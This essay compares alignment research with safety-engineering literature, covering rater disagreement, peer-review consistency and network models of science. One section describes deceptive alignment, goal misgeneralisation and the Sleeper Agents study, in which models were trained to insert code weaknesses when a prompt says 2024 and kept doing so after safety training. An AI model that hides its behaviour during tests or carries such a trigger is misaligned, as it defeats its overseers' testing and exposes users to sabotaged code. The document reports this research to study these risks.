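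Language-model researchers could probably have used research on disagreement between people sooner. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The usual training method turns all the raters' comparisons into a single score for each answer, so it treats much of their disagreement as noise. But people disagree about some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, because they have different values. At CHI in 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each rater would judge a text, and the developer has to decide openly whose judgements to count.

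Roboticists brought some of this knowledge to the safety literature themselves. Anca Dragan, Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık had all worked on how robots learn what people want before they co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a long 2023 review, with Casper and others. It covers raters who make mistakes, raters who disagree, and the difficulty of representing many people's values with one score. The review came out eight months after ChatGPT. An earlier version might have changed what companies did, but a few more citations may not have been enough, because companies were under commercial pressure to use a method that was cheap and worked well enough.

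### Learned goals and deception

In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They asked what would happen if training produced a system with its own goal, which might differ from the one its designers had trained it on. They called this mismatch a failure of inner alignment. In the worst case, deceptive alignment, the system would understand that it was in training and behave well only until it no longer had to.

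Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested the milder half of this idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which went on arXiv in 2021 and appeared at ICML in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the far right and ignored the coin.

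Engineers already knew part of this problem as distribution shift, a standard topic in robustness research. It occurs when a system relies on a pattern in its training data and fails when the pattern changes. Langosco and colleagues added that an agent can keep all its skill and use it for the wrong purpose, which is more dangerous than losing the skill. But a robotics paper that discussed distribution shift without citing them would have left out little of importance.

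Engineering surveys do cover these ideas. The preprint version of the alignment survey by Ji and colleagues treats goal misgeneralisation as one of the main ways alignment fails, using the coin example and citing the ICML paper. For deceptive alignment, it cites the 2019 preprint by Hubinger and colleagues, which never became a conference paper. However, Ji and colleagues are alignment researchers who published in an engineering journal, so their survey can't show that engineers read this work on their own initiative.

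The York papers are better evidence, because safety engineers wrote them. Feakins and colleagues include deceptive alignment as one of the two hazards in their example safety case. Their sources for it include a 2022 LessWrong post by Hubinger and a page on Apollo Research's website, but not the 2019 preprint that introduced the term. They were evidently willing to cite a forum post, and they seem to have used whatever sources were easiest to find.

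Habli and colleagues cited the idea and also changed their argument because of it. Safety engineers traditionally insist that nothing is safe or unsafe in itself, only in a given setting. In their 2025 paper, Habli and colleagues keep that view but make an exception for a model that hides its behaviour during tests or undermines human oversight. They write that such capabilities are concerning regardless of context and that developers should make sure, with high confidence, that models don't have them. This is a considerable concession from people who have argued for the importance of context for years, and it came about six years after Hubinger's preprint.

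For most of those six years, engineers had good reason not to discuss deceptive alignment. In 2019 it was a theoretical possibility, and no existing system did anything like it. An ICSE author testing driverless-car software had no need to consider whether it might deceive its testers. This began to change in January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a way to train models not to scheme, which Feakins and colleagues describe as reducing the risk from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

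*Sleeper Agents* shows only part of what the theory predicts, since the researchers deliberately trained the bad behaviour into the model. Security researchers call this a backdoor and had been publishing on it since 2017, including in *IEEE Access*. The new result was that the behaviour survived training meant to make the model safe. An engineer who relies on test results now needs some reason to believe that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An engineering paper from 2026 that assumes this without comment omits a relevant issue.

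Engineers have dealt with a cruder form of this problem before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this in 2014 by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

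## Effects on the quality of research

If researchers in each literature ignore the other, they could repeat work that the other side has already done, or publish mistakes that someone there would have spotted. Literature reviews could leave out much of the field and mislead the policymakers who read them. Criticism could also appear where the people criticised never see it. A few examples suggest such harms, but nobody has measured how often any of them happens.

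### Evidence for each harm

To show that the separation wastes effort, someone would have to find projects that set out to answer a question the other literature had already answered, then work out what the researchers would have done if they had known. The hazard analysis and interpretability cases meet the first condition fairly well but hardly meet the second. Repetition also isn't always wasteful, because a team that unknowingly rediscovers a result confirms it more independently than a team that set out to confirm it.

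Missed errors would be easier to measure. An experimenter could send the same papers to referees from both literatures and count the errors that only the outsiders found. Nobody seems to have tried this with alignment papers. The closest example is the missing argument that the York engineers found in the safety case template for cyberattacks, but one template can't show how common such gaps are.

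Showing harm to policy requires a longer chain of evidence. A review has to omit one literature, an official has to rely on that review, and the official has to make a decision that the omitted work would have changed. The omission is well documented, since systematic reviews often leave out the forums. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the next step, because it repeated the proposal for "risk cases", which the British defence ministry had already considered and rejected. But nobody has traced a government's decision to such an omission. Simple counts may be more likely to mislead. For example, ETO's list of leading companies could mislead because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

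To test whether criticism goes unheard, an analyst could collect critiques that cross between the literatures and check whether the criticised authors reply, revise their work or cite the critique within, say, two years. The analyst would need to do the same for critiques from within each literature, because authors also ignore plenty of criticism from close colleagues. The anecdotes so far are mixed. The critique by Ahmed and colleagues started no discussion on LessWrong, while Stephen Casper's complaints about interpretability research drew a full reply. But Casper was posting on the forum as a member of the community, which probably helped him get a response.

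### Independent checks in alignment papers

Navaie judges alignment research by the standards of safety engineers, who expect someone other than the designer to check a claim that a system is safe. In commercial aviation, designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and continuous auditing of the assumptions behind the safety case. Navaie doesn't want alignment researchers to copy the aviation figure, because they have no accident statistics to calculate it from and no complete list of the ways a model can fail. But the same principle applies to their work: the worse and less reversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence should be that it won't happen.

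Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study to see how far they met such standards. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), two about interpretability and one about robustness. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

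The sample has only ten papers, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with independent verification is wide, from 0 to 27.8 per cent. If one alignment paper in five were independently verified, a random sample of ten would still contain no verified papers about 11 per cent of the time. Navaie alone coded the papers, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. The full study, which is under way, requires at least 30 papers and two coders.

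The measure also counts only checks that the paper itself cites, so it misses most independent tests, which are usually done after publication. For example, Thomas Heap and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders on random networks would not raise the score of any earlier paper on the method. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. This is reasonable if "common" means more than about a quarter of papers and if the ten are typical, but it doesn't cover what happened to the papers' claims after publication.

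The pilot also doesn't compare venues, so it can't show whether alignment preprints have fewer independent checks than alignment papers at CHI or ICRA. Ten papers from ICRA might well have scored zero too. The pilot doesn't test whether papers that cite both literatures are better verified, either.

The table in Navaie's separate audit of eight influential papers gives the four groups of papers average scores of 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 out of 2 for independent adversarial verification, although Navaie writes that every group scored near zero. The category also covers reproducibility, so some papers probably earned a point for making their work easy to repeat, without anyone having tried to refute it. A second coder scored only three of the eight papers.

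### How consistent are referees?

Engineering venues rely mainly on formal peer review. Some ACM conferences, including ICSE, also have volunteers run the authors' software and award the paper a badge if it works. But for most papers the referees' reports are the only outside check before publication.

The best-known experiments on the consistency of such reports took place at NeurIPS, which is only a rough guide to IEEE and ACM venues because it is a machine-learning conference. The 2014 programme chairs describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) how they sent 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, with results for 882 papers.

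The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 results were similar, even though annual submissions had grown more than fivefold in between. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

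Most of these disagreements were probably about how interesting or important a paper was, not whether it was correct. In four cases, though, one committee accepted a paper that the conference finally rejected for what it considered a fatal flaw. In two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So a second group of readers can catch a serious error that the first group missed, and engineers and forum authors might get this benefit from reading each other. But both NeurIPS committees came from the same pool of referees, so the cases show the value of more readers, not of readers from a different field.

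### Do alignment researchers agree with each other?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI models can judge ideas for safety research. This first required human judgements, which turned out to be very inconsistent. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

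Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two people in the other pair. Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards the overall figure was 49 per cent, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and still felt strongly confident about.

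The study's main figure for human agreement, 77 per cent, comes from 92 pairs of proposals selected because a researcher clearly preferred one to the other. That researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For 50 of these pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and agreement on those was 83 per cent. Safety researchers can therefore agree about the clearest cases, but referees and funders also have to judge less clear ones.

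The team recorded the discussions and looked for the causes of disagreement. The most common cause, at 23 per cent, was that the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21 per cent they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. Only 9 per cent of disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

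This suggests that better knowledge of the literature would settle few disagreements, but the 9 per cent figure may be too low. All ten researchers came from MATS or Constellation, a safety research centre, so they had probably read much of the same work. If neither person in a pair had heard of a relevant ICRA paper, it would not have come up in their discussion.

Disagreement on this scale makes any effect of separation on quality hard to detect. Suppose experts rated alignment papers that cite engineering work against similar papers that don't. Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals, but the NeurIPS results suggest that the ratings would still vary widely, so the study would need many raters to find even a moderate difference. Counting factual errors or failed replications would be more reliable.

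### Review on the forums

*TASTE* received some informal review in the comments on its LessWrong post. One reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough for a considered opinion. The calculation is correct, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. A comment on another post, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, suggested testing whether a model had memorised a paper by giving it only the title and authors and asking for every detail it could recall. Asking the same of a model trained before the paper came out would show how much could be guessed from the title.

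A good referee might have made either point. On a forum, other readers can see the objection and the author can answer it in public, whereas most conferences keep referees' reports confidential. But these posts happened to attract careful readers, and many posts attract none. Commenters can also see earlier comments and votes, so ten approving comments are not ten independent judgements. For the same reason, it would be difficult to repeat the NeurIPS experiment on a forum.

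LessWrong also has a slower form of quality control. In its annual review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, assess them in writing and vote on which have proved most valuable. Because the posts are at least a year old, reviewers know things that a conference referee can't, such as whether anybody used the idea. However, the voters come from much the same community that first read the posts, and they vote on a post's overall value, so a useful post with a false claim in it could do well.

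Public replication is probably the strongest check on quality in the forum and preprint literature. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* includes comments from outside researchers, some of whom had repeated its experiments. Most refereed papers include no comments of this kind. But the paper's authors chose whom to invite, and no rule requires other laboratories to publish outside comments with their work.

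### The case for separation

Some separation between the two literatures may improve research. In 1954 an influential study convinced medical researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and for decades they believed that acid caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned this view in the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner.

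The philosopher Kevin Zollman turned this kind of argument into a computer model in 2007, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In a medical illustration of the model, an old drug works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one works for 50.1 per cent, but doctors know only that the new drug's rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.

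In each round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug, from which they learn nothing new. Everyone then updates their belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. For one batch of results with the new drug, the rule works out as:

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

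Suppose a doctor is 52% confident that a new drug is better than the old one, and it then works for only 480 of 1,000 patients. Successes minus failures is −40, so the odds shrink by a factor of about 0.85 and the doctor's confidence falls to 48%. The doctor goes back to the old drug, although the new one is better. A batch at least this bad occurs about one time in ten.

If all the doctors go back to the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one and the group stays wrong for good. When all the doctors are connected, an unlucky run of bad results reaches all of them at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some don't see the bad results and keep testing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups reached the truth more often but took longer.

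The result holds only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model with a much wider range of settings. For groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank when the group was larger or each researcher collected more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the truth and the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

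In the abstract of a 2016 preprint of their paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract omits this phrase, but they still argue in the paper that there are better ways to keep researchers testing an unpopular idea. Researchers who are stubborn or like to explore will continue to test it whatever their colleagues find, and a community can demand more data before it drops a theory. None of these requires anyone to ignore good evidence. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers often tried the option they thought was worse, the fully connected groups did better than the rings.

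Later models suggest that imitation causes more of the trouble than communication does. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists collected data, built theories and copied parts of each other's theories. The scientists could see how well a theory fitted the data they had but not how well it fitted the simulated world, and all of them overestimated their theories. When they strongly preferred to copy whatever looked most successful, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer ideas and failed to find better theories. *Better than Best* reports a similar effect in a different model. Groups did better when their members copied a solution that beat their own, rather than always the best one available.

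Social pressure is another problem. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models researchers who want to agree with their neighbours and finds that they are generally less likely to choose the better option. Visible votes on a forum or a referee's known preferences could create such pressure.

Some evidence also comes from real research. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised research communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments behind them were not independent. This is a correlation, and such communities may differ in other ways. The study also concerns how closely connected researchers on one question are, so it may be more a warning about each alignment community on its own than an argument for keeping the two apart.

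Alignment research meets some of Zollman's conditions. The questions are hard and the data often can't distinguish between rival answers, but far more than ten people now work on them. Even the doctors in the ring are all connected through their neighbours, so a good result eventually reaches everyone. Two literatures with no links would be worse off, because one could settle on a wrong answer and never learn that the other had found the right one. The models therefore support having few links more than having none.

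Deceptive alignment is probably the best example in favour of separation. Forum authors took it up while it was still only a theory, and referees at an engineering conference in 2019 might well have told them to work on something else. Forum authors could pursue the idea because they had somewhere to publish and people willing to fund the work, and reading every relevant IEEE paper would not have changed that. Separate venues with separate standards can let researchers pursue unpopular ideas even if everyone reads both.

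Temporary isolation can also help with a specific test. The four teams that made images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked without contact so that one team's mistake couldn't influence the others. They knew about each other and had agreed to compare their results afterward, whereas engineers and forum authors who don't read each other have no such agreement.

### Speed, openness and checking

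Quick and open publication has advantages for unfinished work. *TastyBench*, a 2025 LessWrong post, described itself as an early research update and asked for comments. It measured models' research taste by testing whether they could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Its authors already suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste, and a conference would probably have rejected a study whose authors doubted their own method. Because it was on a forum, Baig and colleagues could find and cite it the following year.

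Openness can also speed up corrections. İlter's first count of untraceable citations in AI surveys was badly inflated, and İlter replaced it after a reader questioned it. A referee might have caught the mistake before publication. Without one, the wrong figure was public until the correction, and anyone who had already quoted it would have had to notice the change.

Refereed papers are easier to rely on later because the publisher keeps a fixed version. arXiv keeps every version of a preprint, so a reader can check which one an author cited. Forum authors can edit a post after others have cited it, and a company can change or remove a page on its own site. Such changes matter little for a passing remark, but a good deal when somebody wants to know exactly what a developer claimed about a model two years ago.

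How much checking a claim needs depends on what people will do with it. A mistaken idea in a forum post may waste a few researchers' time, but a mistaken claim that a model is safe could lead a company to release it. By Navaie's principle, a safety claim like this needs stronger evidence than forum comments or three conference referees usually provide.
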